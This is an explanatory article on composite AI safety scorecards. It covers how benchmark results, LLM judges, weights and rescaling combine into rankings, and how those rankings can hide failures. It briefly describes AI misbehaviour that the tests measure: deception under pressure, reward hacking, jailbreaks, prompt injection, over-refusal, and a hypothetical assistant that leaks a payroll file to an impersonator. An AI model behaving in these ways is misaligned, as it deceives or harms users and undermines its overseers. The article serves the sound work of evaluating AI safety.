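# Composite AI safety scorecards and integrated safety evaluation

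## What a composite safety scorecard is and what it could hide

A composite AI safety scorecard is a single number, grade or rank computed from a model's results on several safety tests. One test might check whether a chatbot will help with a biological weapon, another whether it lies when a user pressures it, and another whether it treats job applicants differently by race or sex. Few people outside the field can make sense of a page of thirty such results, so scorecard publishers combine them.

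Economists and statisticians were ranking countries with composite indicators before AI safety testing existed. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) defines a composite indicator as a set of individual indicators compiled into one index on the basis of an underlying model. Ideally, the index measures a concept with many dimensions that no single indicator could capture, such as competitiveness or sustainability. Safety seems to be such a concept, but a combined score could hide failures that testing the whole system on a realistic task would reveal. Both the way scores are combined and the underlying tests could contribute to this problem, and they need different remedies.

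### From a prompt to a rank

An evaluator wants to know whether Larch, a hypothetical language model, would help someone make a biological weapon. Biological misuse is a risk category, a class of harm that a test is supposed to cover. Other risk categories include privacy and deception. The evaluator cannot observe how Larch behaves with every future user, so she uses a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. This lets her put the same questions to every model. Her benchmark has 200 prompts, each a harmful request.

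Software sends the prompts to Larch and stores the answers, which must then be graded as safe or unsafe. Reading them by hand is slow, so a second large language model (LLM) often grades them, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives each answer with a rubric, a written set of grading criteria. The rubric here counts an answer as safe if it refuses or gives no usable detail. The judge makes mistakes. For example, it may pass an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the recipe. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also warns that automation draws evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can grade easily, which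 may not be what they set out to measure.

Larch's judge marks 188 of the 200 answers as safe, or 94%. That 94 is a component score, the result on one benchmark before it is combined with others. Whether it reflects how Larch would respond to a determined, patient attacker is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. For instance, the rubric cannot distinguish a model that is unwilling to produce harmful material from one that is unable to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may be judged less safe, because it can produce harmful material that GPT-2 cannot.

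A benchmark made only of harmful requests would also give a score of 100 to a model that refused everything. Scorecards can correct for this by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to store bleach safely, and penalizing over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

Suppose Larch's scorecard has four components, each with 200 prompts and scored on a scale where 100 is best, and two other invented models take the same tests.

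| Model | Biological misuse | Privacy | Deception | Harmless requests answered | Composite | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 94 | 92 | 38 | 92 | 79 | 1 |
| Maple | 78 | 77 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 2 |
| Alder | 70 | 81 | 69 | 72 | 73 | 3 |

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns component scores into the composite. This scorecard uses the simplest one, the mean. A reader who sees only the last column sees 800 marked answers reduced to a rank of 1, and each step loses information: the judge's mark does not show the wording of the answer, the component score of 94 does not show which twelve prompts went wrong, the composite of 79 does not show the deception score, and the rank does not show that Larch leads by only three points.

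### What the number can hide

Larch ranks first on the composite even though the judge caught it deceiving in 62% of the test cases, because its good results elsewhere make up for its very poor deception score. Statisticians call this compensation. It produces a masked failure, which is a failure that a component score shows but the composite hides.

A weighted average can rank a system that scores zero on the most important component above one that does moderately well on every component. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a short proof that this is possible with any weighted average of two or more components, as long as each carries some weight. For example, with four equally weighted components, a system that scores zero on the most important one and 100 on the other three averages 75, which places it above a system that scores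 70 on all four. Real leaderboards contain milder cases. In the frontier-risk ranking of *DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, the model with the highest overall score also has the lowest score on manipulation.

Reporting the component scores reveals failures that the composite masks, such as the 38 in Larch's row of the table. But each component score is itself an average over prompts, so it can hide a pattern of failures. If all twelve of Larch's failures on biological misuse came from requests disguised as laboratory-safety questions, the score of 94 would conceal a reliable way around Larch's safeguards. For this reason, *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, recommends counting failures by type of case.

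A coverage gap is a risk that no component tests. None of Larch's four benchmarks tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If Larch warmly agreed with a user who planned to stop taking his heart medication, its scores would not change. Publishing the component scores would not reveal the gap, because none of them measures sycophancy. The evaluator has to publish a list of what she left out and then find or build another benchmark. Real scorecards also have such gaps, sometimes deliberately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index for language models, lists deception, sycophancy, disclosure of personal data and several forms of bias as future scope. The company chose to start with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leave for later those where the right response depends on judgment or context. That is a defensible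 way to begin, and the list is public, but a buyer who sees only the index cannot tell that a high score is no evidence about sycophancy.

The hardest failures to see are interaction gaps, which arise only when conditions that evaluators tested separately occur together. On the privacy benchmark, Larch nearly always refused when users asked outright for people's home addresses. Suppose it had also reliably sent the right attachment to the right recipient on a benchmark for office tasks, and a company then made it a personnel assistant with access to staff records and outgoing email. A stranger posing as an auditor emails to ask for the payroll file, and Larch treats the request as routine and sends the file. Neither benchmark could have recorded this failure, because the privacy benchmark had no mailbox and the office benchmark had no private data.

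Reporting the component scores does not help with an interaction gap. It may make the problem slightly worse, because readers who see two good scores side by side may infer that the combination is fine too. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes a related pattern in which a model can look strong on safety and helpfulness separately but do poorly on a test that requires both withholding what is forbidden and supplying what is allowed.

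Interaction gaps should be treated separately from coverage gaps, even though any combination somebody has thought of, such as "private data plus a mailbox", can become one more component once somebody writes a benchmark for it. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and no evaluator will write a benchmark for each. The evaluator also has to look for the two kinds of gap in different places. She can use a taxonomy of risks to discover that nobody tested for sycophancy, but to find the payroll failure she needs to know what Larch is connected to and who can write to it.

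### Two meanings of "holistic"

People who build broad test batteries and people who consider them inadequate can both call their approach "holistic", but they mean different things by it.

In one sense, holistic evaluation means running many separate tests side by side. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from a Stanford project usually known as HELM, set this pattern. It called for broad coverage with an explicit account of what was missing, several measures on every task, and the same conditions for every model. HELM had 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measure, among them accuracy, bias and toxicity, and the team covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Measuring everything on the same scenarios was meant to expose trade-offs, so evaluation can be holistic in this sense without a composite score. The team was evaluating the language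 model, "not a scenario-specific system". Summing or averaging such separate results, or simply reading them as a list, is additive measurement.

"Holistic" can also mean a single test of the whole system in its setting, usually called integrated evaluation. The evaluator takes the model together with its tools, safeguards and surroundings, and gives it a task in which several risks can arise at once. For Larch, she would set up the personnel assistant with dummy records and a working mailbox, let people use it for a week, and have somebody write in posing as the auditors. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, took a similar approach in a pilot programme called ARIA. It tested applications such as a meal planner, using fixed prompts and two kinds of human tester, some trying to break the application and others using it as they might in ordinary life. An application could fail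 by releasing restricted information or by withholding information it should have given.

Users interact with a product that combines the model with a search function, filters and instructions from the company that built the product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that an organisation that relies on tests of a single access layer, often one that ordinary users never touch, cannot know whether the system they use behaves the same way.

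Integrated evaluation also has limitations. Testing a model for a week as a personnel assistant gives only weak evidence of how it would behave in a coding tool, and a realistic setting is expensive to build and hard to reproduce exactly. The results can also still be combined into a composite score. NIST summarised its ARIA results in an index from 0 to 10, and an index based on realistic tests can hide a failure just as one based on prompts can.

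### The case for a single number and the case against it

The simplest argument for a composite scorecard is that it helps readers compare models. When each developer chooses its own tests, readers cannot compare the results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* argues that the organisation's own dashboard gives readers an "apples-to-apples" comparison because the Center runs the same evaluations on every model itself. However, it is the common tests that make the models comparable, and the average only makes the result quick to read.

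A single result is also easier to publicize. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses companies rather than models, starts from the premise that competition may reward profit over safety. It aims to counter this with reputational pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable. A newspaper can report that a company came last but will not print a matrix of results. According to the OECD handbook, a composite is also easier for readers without technical training to interpret than many separate indicators.

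Another argument for composites, which their defenders could press harder, is that a busy reader given thirty component scores will combine them in her head anyway, using weights that nobody can inspect. People can at least challenge a published aggregation rule.

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single summary score can capture something real and win policymakers' attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weighting arbitrary. This objection is serious in AI safety, where nobody has a principled way to weigh instructions for a pathogen against a biased reference letter. Larch's scorecard still weighs them against each other, because any average gives its components relative weights. The handbook also warns that composites can hide serious failings when the method is not transparent,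 and can lead to bad policy when their builders ignore whatever is hard to measure.

Pressure on developers also has a downside. Larch's developer can raise the composite by one point by raising either the deception score from 38 to 42 or the share of harmless requests answered from 92% to 96%. A developer who cares only about the ranking will do whichever is easier.

These are good objections to publishing a composite score alone, but they are much weaker when the composite is published with its component scores and the rule for combining them. The non-aggregators' remedy, publishing only the table of separate scores, does not close coverage gaps or interaction gaps. For a system like the personnel assistant, whether separate tests are enough is a more serious question than whether to average their scores.

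### The decisions a score may feed

How much this matters depends on what people use the score for. A buyer choosing a model will take one of the candidates regardless, so a ranking is at least the right kind of information. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidelines, NIST expects sound, well-communicated evaluations to inform procurement. It considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. The buyer's priorities may still differ from the publisher's. For example, a firm that wants Larch to negotiate with its suppliers should give the 38 far more weight than it has in the mean.

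A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is safe enough, which a ranking cannot show because the best of three unsafe models is still unsafe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sensibly argues that a composite may be used to rank systems that have already met the safety limits, but not to decide whether they have met them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that in practice benchmark scores can become the justification for deployment, though they may reveal little about how a model behaves in long conversations, when using tools or against attackers who adapt.

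Regulators need something even firmer, because companies will design towards any rule that carries a penalty. Researchers have started to build tools for regulators. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) turns benchmark results into graded scores for use with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Much then depends on where the grade boundaries are set and what goes into the grades. A regulator that set the pass mark at a composite of 75 would pass Larch and fail Alder, even though Alder has no component score below 69.

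## How existing scorecards are built

Larch's scorecard had four tests of equal size, scored them on one scale and took a simple average. Published scorecards are less uniform, and two products that both rank models by safety may have almost no tests in common.

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, launched in late 2025, averages six tests of dangerous behaviour. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent on its AILuminate benchmark. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out the rules for version 1.0. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the home of the HELM project, added a safety leaderboard with *HELM Safety* (2024) because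 developers' reporting was fairly standardized for capabilities but mostly not for safety. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, most recently in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems for weaknesses, instead reports each benchmark separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Product | What it covers | Subject of the test | Marking | Overall result | Main limits |
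|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index | Virology, jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying, deception and harm in text games | Frontier models | Differs by test | Mean of six scores, 0–100, lower is safer | No test of over-refusal |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Weapons, offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety, and harmless counterparts | Developers' own services; open-weight models without safety classifiers | Refused or answered | Mean weighted towards refusals | Tool calls, privacy and bias left for later |
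| AILuminate v1.0 | 12 hazards | Chat systems, some with added moderation | Specialized evaluator models | Five grades, four of them relative to a reference model | Single artificial prompts, in English |
| HELM Safety | Harmful requests, over-refusal, social bias | Models | Safety classifier; answer key for bias | Mean of five scores | Four of five benchmarks saturated |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 37 indicators in six domains | Nine companies | Seven experts | Letter grade averaged across experts | Relies partly on what companies disclose |
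| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas | Models and agents | Rates of failure | Separate results | Models have taken different numbers of tests |

### What the scorecards test

AILuminate comes closest to a pure test of refusals. Its twelve hazards include physical ones such as violent crime and weapons capable of mass killing, non-physical ones such as defamation and privacy breaches, and two that depend on context: sexual content and unqualified professional advice. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who are naive or moderately knowledgeable, so a good grade is weak evidence that the system would resist a skilled attacker.

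Artificial Analysis starts from a shorter list of harms: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It combines adapted versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with one of its own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether common tricks can get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

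Results on FORTRESS show that models that resist harmful requests can also over-refuse, or turn down benign requests, so a buyer needs both scores to judge a model. Scale Labs, which publishes the test, points out that evaluators often measure over-refusal and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) on separate benchmarks. In FORTRESS, each harmful prompt has its own rubric and a benign version. The original paper, *FORTRESS* (2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score among the models it highlights, about 14 out of 100, but also the highest over-refusal score, about 22. DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78 and almost no over-refusals.

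HELM Safety also checks for over-refusal with XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Three of its other benchmarks, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, consist of harmful or adversarial requests. The fifth, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias.

Four of the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index have little to do with refusals. MASK measures how easily pressure leads a model to give answers it has reason to think false. Machiavelli tests for strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and TextQuests Harm counts harmful actions in text adventure games. The fourth uses very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam to measure overconfidence. If a model says it is 90% sure of every answer but gets only 30% right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 60 percentage points, and the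 index treats a large gap of this kind as a risk. The other two tests measure how well a model resists jailbreaks and how useful it is for dual-use virology questions, whose answers could serve medicine or a weapons programme.

Overconfidence arguably belongs in the Risk Index, since an engineer who trusts a confidently wrong answer may get somebody hurt. The equal weighting is harder to defend. In a plain average of six scores, a ten-point improvement in calibration on exam questions cancels a ten-point increase in help with dual-use virology, and few people who worry about pandemics would accept that trade. The index also has no counterpart to XSTest, although a model that refused everything would do terribly on the capability leaderboards that the Center publishes alongside it.

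The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers check, for example, whether a company has published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers, neither of which can be learned by prompting a model. A company could therefore deserve a poor grade even if its model refuses nearly every harmful request.

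### The system under test

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any filters the developers run there. It runs open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) locally and without safety classifiers. These classifiers are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers.

The company says it aims to simulate how a motivated actor could engage with each model. Someone who wants a weapon recipe from a proprietary model has to get past the developer's filter, but can download an open-weight model and run it without one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia make a similar point in a joint paper on open-weight risks. They warn that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that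 providers can no longer enforce their own safeguards everywhere.

This comparison is fair for the attacker's case, and if anything it makes open-weight models look safer than they are. Artificial Analysis removes the filter but leaves the model's own training in place, whereas the same attacker could also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples he chooses. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning can weaken built-in protections without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.

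A hospital that runs an open-weight model behind a good classifier is using a system that the Artificial Analysis index never tested. For its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons graded two Mistral models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, with and without a filter on their answers. Each got a Fair without the filter and a Good with it. Two models and coarse grades are limited evidence, but they suggest that part of any gap between open-weight and proprietary models on the index comes from filters rather than from training.

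None of these set-ups gives the model much to act on. Artificial Analysis lists "malicious tool calls" as future scope. A tool call is an instruction from the model to another program, such as one to send an email or delete a file. The company says it postponed bias, manipulation and data privacy because they depend on judgment or context, but it puts tool calls under cybersecurity, where offensive hacking is already in scope.

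The most likely reason for the delay is that tool calls do not fit the scoring method. Whether a tool call does harm can depend on who asked for it, as with Larch's payroll file. A score based on refusals and answers also has no obvious way to count cases where a model accepts a reasonable request and then does something harmful while completing it. Until the company adds tests of tool calls, its index cannot provide evidence about such failures. The Center for AI Safety's two game-based tests do let a model take actions, but only in fictional settings.

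### From answers to grades

AILuminate uses a set of specialized evaluator models to check whether each response violates a written standard. MLCommons then turns the share of violations into a grade by comparing it with a reference, which combines the results of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

If the reference produces 40 violations in 1,000 responses, a system with 20 to 60 violations, or half to one and a half times as many, earns a Good. Fewer than 20 earns a Very Good, more than 60 and up to 120 earns a Fair, and more than 120 earns a Poor. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, a violation rate below 0.1%, and none of the fifteen systems on the published list met it.

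A buyer can learn from a relative grade whether a safer alternative is easy to obtain, but the grade can change even when the tested system does not. A system with 35 violations is Good against the reference above. If small open-weight models improved so that a new reference produced only 20 violations, the same system would drop to Fair. If a regulator required a grade of "at least Good", the strictness of the rule would therefore depend on the progress of small open-weight models. MLCommons cautions that a good grade means the risk is as low as or lower than that of the reference within the tested scope, not that the system is free of risk.

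The overall grade also depends on a count that weights all violations equally. Under the standard, giving financial or medical advice without a disclaimer counts as much as helping with a nerve agent. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so readers can tell the two apart. It acknowledges substantial uncertainty in the results, because a different sample of prompts, a mistake by an evaluator model or a second answer to the same prompt could each change them. A system close to a grade boundary might get a different grade if tested again.

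The Future of Life Institute has seven researchers and governance experts grade each company from A to F in each domain, against absolute standards. They review public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. The evidence cut-off for the Summer 2026 edition was 3 June. Experts can weigh material that no automated judge handles well, such as whether a promise to pause development has an escape clause. But each reviewer decides how much every indicator counts. The Institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split between B and D.

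Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated report from the news agency AFP. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral took the last three places and received failing grades. Companies with weak safety practices may have had little to report, or reviewers may have marked down companies for what they could not see. Probably both happened, and the final grade does not separate the two. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the grading framework does not suit its approach to developing models. It releases open models, and a framework that gives credit for controls on a company's own service may well undervalue what such a developer can do. That would not explain Mistral's missing safety framework or weak benchmark performance, which the Institute also criticized.

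### Combining the results

The Center for AI Safety and HELM Safety both use a plain mean. How neutral that choice is depends on whether the components still distinguish one model from another. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes item-by-item data for 81 models from version 1.17.0 of the HELM Safety leaderboard. Its pages *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team* mark four of the five benchmarks as saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that the results barely separate them.

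SimpleSafetyTests is saturated but still useful. It consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and a developer should worry if its model fails many of them. But the test adds almost nothing to a ranking of good models. Because the top models score nearly the same on four of the five components, their order on the leaderboard could depend largely on BBQ, whose effective weight may then be far above the one fifth in the formula.

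The saturated scores on HELM Safety show that models have learned to refuse plain requests and old attacks, but not whether they can resist new ones. HarmBench wrapped its harmful requests in 16 attack methods. HELM Safety puts the same requests to the model directly, as the Stanford AIMS Lab notes, and grades the answers with a different classifier. Anthropic Red Team began as a record of people attacking a live model and adjusting as they went, but HELM Safety reuses the transcripts as a fixed set of prompts.

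Artificial Analysis does not use a plain mean. It combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, R, with the rate of compliance on harmless ones, C, in what it calls a "refusal-weighted mean". In symbols, the score is

S = wR + (1 − w)C,

where w is the weight on refusals. The company gives priority to refusals because of the gravity of the harms, so w is above one half. Anyone comparing two models with similar totals should find out how far above, because the exact weight can decide which comes first.

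In an example built from FORTRESS scores, the choice of weights decides which of two models ranks first. Subtracting the benchmark's risk and over-refusal scores from 100 makes higher better on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scores about 86 on harmful requests and 78 on harmless ones, while OpenAI's o1 scores about 78 and 95. With equal weights, o1 leads by 86.6 to 82.1. With three quarters of the weight on harmful requests, Claude leads by 84.0 to 82.4. The order switches when that weight reaches about 0.69, and reasonable people could prefer a weight on either side of it. Both models are old, and a FORTRESS risk score is not the same as a refusal rate, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models and to refusal rates.

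Combining two rates into an index requires choosing a weight, but the index can at least report both rates, as FORTRESS does with its two scores.

### Scorecards inside scorecards

Some scorecards use other scorecards as indicators. Earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's index included HELM Safety and TrustLLM, another composite of benchmarks, which covers the trustworthiness of language models. Reviewers for the Summer 2026 edition again received benchmark results as evidence. According to its comments, Alibaba Cloud performed better on benchmarks than expected, while Mistral performed weakly and should improve. The index had 35 indicators in the Winter 2025 edition and has 37 in the Summer 2026 edition, so a reader tracing a grade back to its sources has to start from the indicator list for the same edition.

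Nesting makes single results very hard to see in a company's overall grade. HarmBench, for example, is one of five components in HELM Safety. Suppose HELM Safety is one of seven indicators under current harms, the number in the Winter 2025 edition, and current harms is one of six domains. If every layer used equal weights, HarmBench would determine 1/5 × 1/7 × 1/6 of the grade, or about half a percent. A drop from a perfect HarmBench score to zero would lower the grade by about 0.02 on the four-point scale. The reviewers set their own weights, so the real figure might be larger or smaller, and nobody outside the panel can calculate it.

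A second problem with nesting is that a benchmark can keep its name while its content changes. HarmBench includes 16 methods of attack, but HELM Safety uses a version with none. A reader who sees an index that includes HELM Safety might look up HarmBench and wrongly assume that the score reflects those attacks. Artificial Analysis handles this well by adding "-AA" to the names of the public tests it has adapted, so readers can at least tell that FORTRESS-AA and FORTRESS may give different results.

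Including one scorecard in another can still be useful. The Future of Life Institute assesses nine companies on everything from whistleblowing to watermarks, and writing its own test of harmful requests would be wasteful when Stanford already runs one under the same conditions for every model. Nesting causes problems when the outer scorecard reports only the inner one's total, without its parts, or when two of its inputs contain the same benchmark and so count one result twice.

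### Reporting without a total

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, released in December 2026, shows no overall score on its front page. The company publishes a report for each of 78 model releases, with the model's result on every benchmark it was tested on. The tracker covers nine risk areas, of which four are catastrophic (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five are general.

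The benchmarks use different units. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt. For reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each figure is still an average that can hide a pattern, but readers can tell what was averaged, which they can't do with a score such as "79 out of 100 for safety."

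Building a fair total from the tracker would also be difficult. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on chemical misuse and only 20 on reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's report contains 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon's contains 8. Averaging whichever tests each model was given would favor models that weren't given the hard ones, and averaging only shared tests would discard much of the data.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them leaking into training data, and it collects new attacks through public competitions with prizes. Participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models across 19 of these competitions since September 2024. The attackers adapt, which is an advantage over HELM Safety's fixed transcripts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, adds that safeguards against chemical and biological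 misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which a benchmark of single prompts would miss. Because the test items are private, outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's account of what they contain.

That trust matters because Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models appear in the tracker. The changelog for 2 December credits Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark. It also lists results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is the name of Gray Swan's own line of models. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and the ties have not obviously led to favourable results for anyone. Nvidia's open model was the easiest to compromise through prompt injection.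 But Gray Swan also sells protection against the weaknesses it measures, so it benefits when the results look alarming.

Artificial Analysis has similar connections. It chose its first harms from those that industry partners identified as most concerning, and launched the index alongside a taxonomy of risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on the same day Nvidia released tools, built around the same taxonomy, for testing models and training away their weaknesses. Gray Swan is among the taxonomy's supporting partners, and the tracker's five general risk areas match the taxonomy's five almost word for word. A shared taxonomy makes results easier to compare, but two scorecards built from the same list of risks are likely to have the same coverage gaps, so agreement between them is weaker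 evidence of safety than it appears.

### What 210 benchmarks cover

Whatever rule a publisher chooses, its scorecard can cover only what the available benchmarks measure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in January 2026 and sorted them by what their builders knew about the risk beforehand. Of these, 170 (81%) test for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a risk that researchers only partly understand, such as by using software to rewrite prompts until one succeeds. Five test for problems that are familiar from other machine-learning research but that safety testers have mostly neglected, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two could find risks that nobody had anticipated.

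The 81% is less worrying than it sounds, because some tests, such as whether models help with nerve agents, ought to begin with a known risk. A count of benchmarks also gives an obscure test the same weight as one that every developer runs. It is more worrying that the reviewers found weaknesses in tool use and failures over several steps of reasoning largely unexplored among the 33 exploratory benchmarks, since one would expect interaction gaps in those areas.

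Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, use a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Such a rate doesn't account for how often the situation arises in real use. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests for a certain kind of harmful help. A million conversations would produce 20 failures if one in a thousand contains such a request, but only two if one in ten thousand does. Their calculations with real-world prevalence show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

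A pass or fail rate also leaves out how bad each failure is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the builders' own judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Even when a scale has levels, equal steps in points may not represent equal differences in severity. When the Future of Life Institute converts letter grades into points, it counts the step from F to D the same as the step from B to A, though a reader worried about catastrophe might consider the first step far more important.

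The easiest improvement that Yu and colleagues recommend is to state plainly which risks a benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include such a statement. MLCommons and Artificial Analysis both publish one with their scorecards.

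## Choosing scales, weights and an aggregation rule

Anyone who combines component scores has to decide which end of each scale counts as safe, how to make the scales comparable, how much weight to give each score and which formula to use. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks first, even if the test results stay the same.

*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) reports a set of results small enough to check by hand. The benchmark tests how language-model agents handle stored memories over long interactions. It has 24 scripted episodes for each of five risks: relying on a stale fact, choosing wrongly between conflicting facts, leaking one user's information to another, reusing a memory the user has revoked, and breaking a standing constraint such as "do not send". The table shows how many episodes each model passed.

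| Model | Stale | Conflict | Leakage | Revoked | Constraint | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 24 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 | 18 | 3 | 19 | 22 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 20 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 18 | 19 | 10 | 21 | 21 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15 | 18 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 78 |

These are small models, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the systems most people use. There is also too little data to rank even these five. Some gaps look convincing on their own, such as 1 against 10 on leakage, but among 50 pairwise comparisons a few will look large by chance. None of the differences remains statistically significant after Jiang and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. The table is still useful for working through the arithmetic.

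### Which direction is safe

Some benchmarks report passes or refusals, where higher is safer, and others report successful attacks, where lower is safer. Subtracting a score from 100 converts one into the other. With the arithmetic mean, the builder gets the same answer whether she converts the scores before or after aggregating them, but with most other rules the answers differ.

The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the geometric mean of the pass rates is about 40%, but that of the failure rates is zero, which looks like a perfect record. The model broke no constraints, and that single zero failure rate makes the whole product zero despite the model's 23 failures on leakage.

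It is easy to mix up whether a higher score on a scale is better or worse. The abstract of *MemRiskBench* describes a model with a 78% average that may still leak data in 4% of episodes. In the results, the model with that average *passes* 4% of the leakage episodes, so the abstract appears to have reported a pass rate as a failure rate.

Sometimes a scale's direction is a matter of judgment. By default, the benchmark fails an agent that refuses to act, although Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refusing is the safe outcome in the leakage and constraint episodes. They also publish scores that count those refusals as passes. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1 out of 24 on leakage by default, but its 23 failures may include refusals as well as leaks. A scorecard builder who uses only the default score will count some safe refusals as unsafe behavior.

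### Making scores comparable

Percentages share a unit but not necessarily a meaning. A score of 90% could be poor on a list of blunt requests and excellent against skilled attackers. Other components may not be percentages at all. The OECD handbook describes several ways to rescale indicators before combining them, and the two most useful to know are min–max scaling and standardization:

min–max score = (x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

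standardized score = (x − average score) / standard deviation

Min–max scaling gives the worst model on each component a 0 and the best a 1. Standardization measures how many standard deviations a model is from the average. Both methods give components a similar spread, but the OECD handbook warns that min–max scaling can stretch a narrow range of scores and so increase that component's effect on the composite.

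Rescaling the scores can reverse a ranking even when the weights and formula stay the same. Among the four larger models in the table, Phi-3.5-mini beats Qwen2.5-7B by 74.2% to 72.5% on an equally weighted average of the five raw pass rates. After min–max scaling across those four models, Qwen2.5-7B leads by 0.77 to 0.65. Most of the change comes from the constraint episodes, where Phi-3.5-mini passed 21 and the other three models each passed 22. Min–max scaling converts that one-episode difference into a score of 0 for Phi-3.5-mini and 1 for the others. Standardization also reverses the order.

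Adding Qwen2.5-1.5B to the comparison puts Phi ahead again, 0.72 to 0.69. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, passed all 24 constraint episodes, which widens the range from one episode to three, so Phi's extra failure lowers its score less. A developer could therefore gain or lose a place because the publisher added somebody else's model.

Fixed anchors avoid this problem. Builders can leave pass rates on their original scale or measure every model against a reference system, as MLCommons does, though changing the reference creates other difficulties. They can also sort scores into bands, which are easy to read but discard most of the differences within each band. I don't think any of these methods is neutral, but with a fixed anchor, a model's score changes only when its behaviour or the anchor changes.

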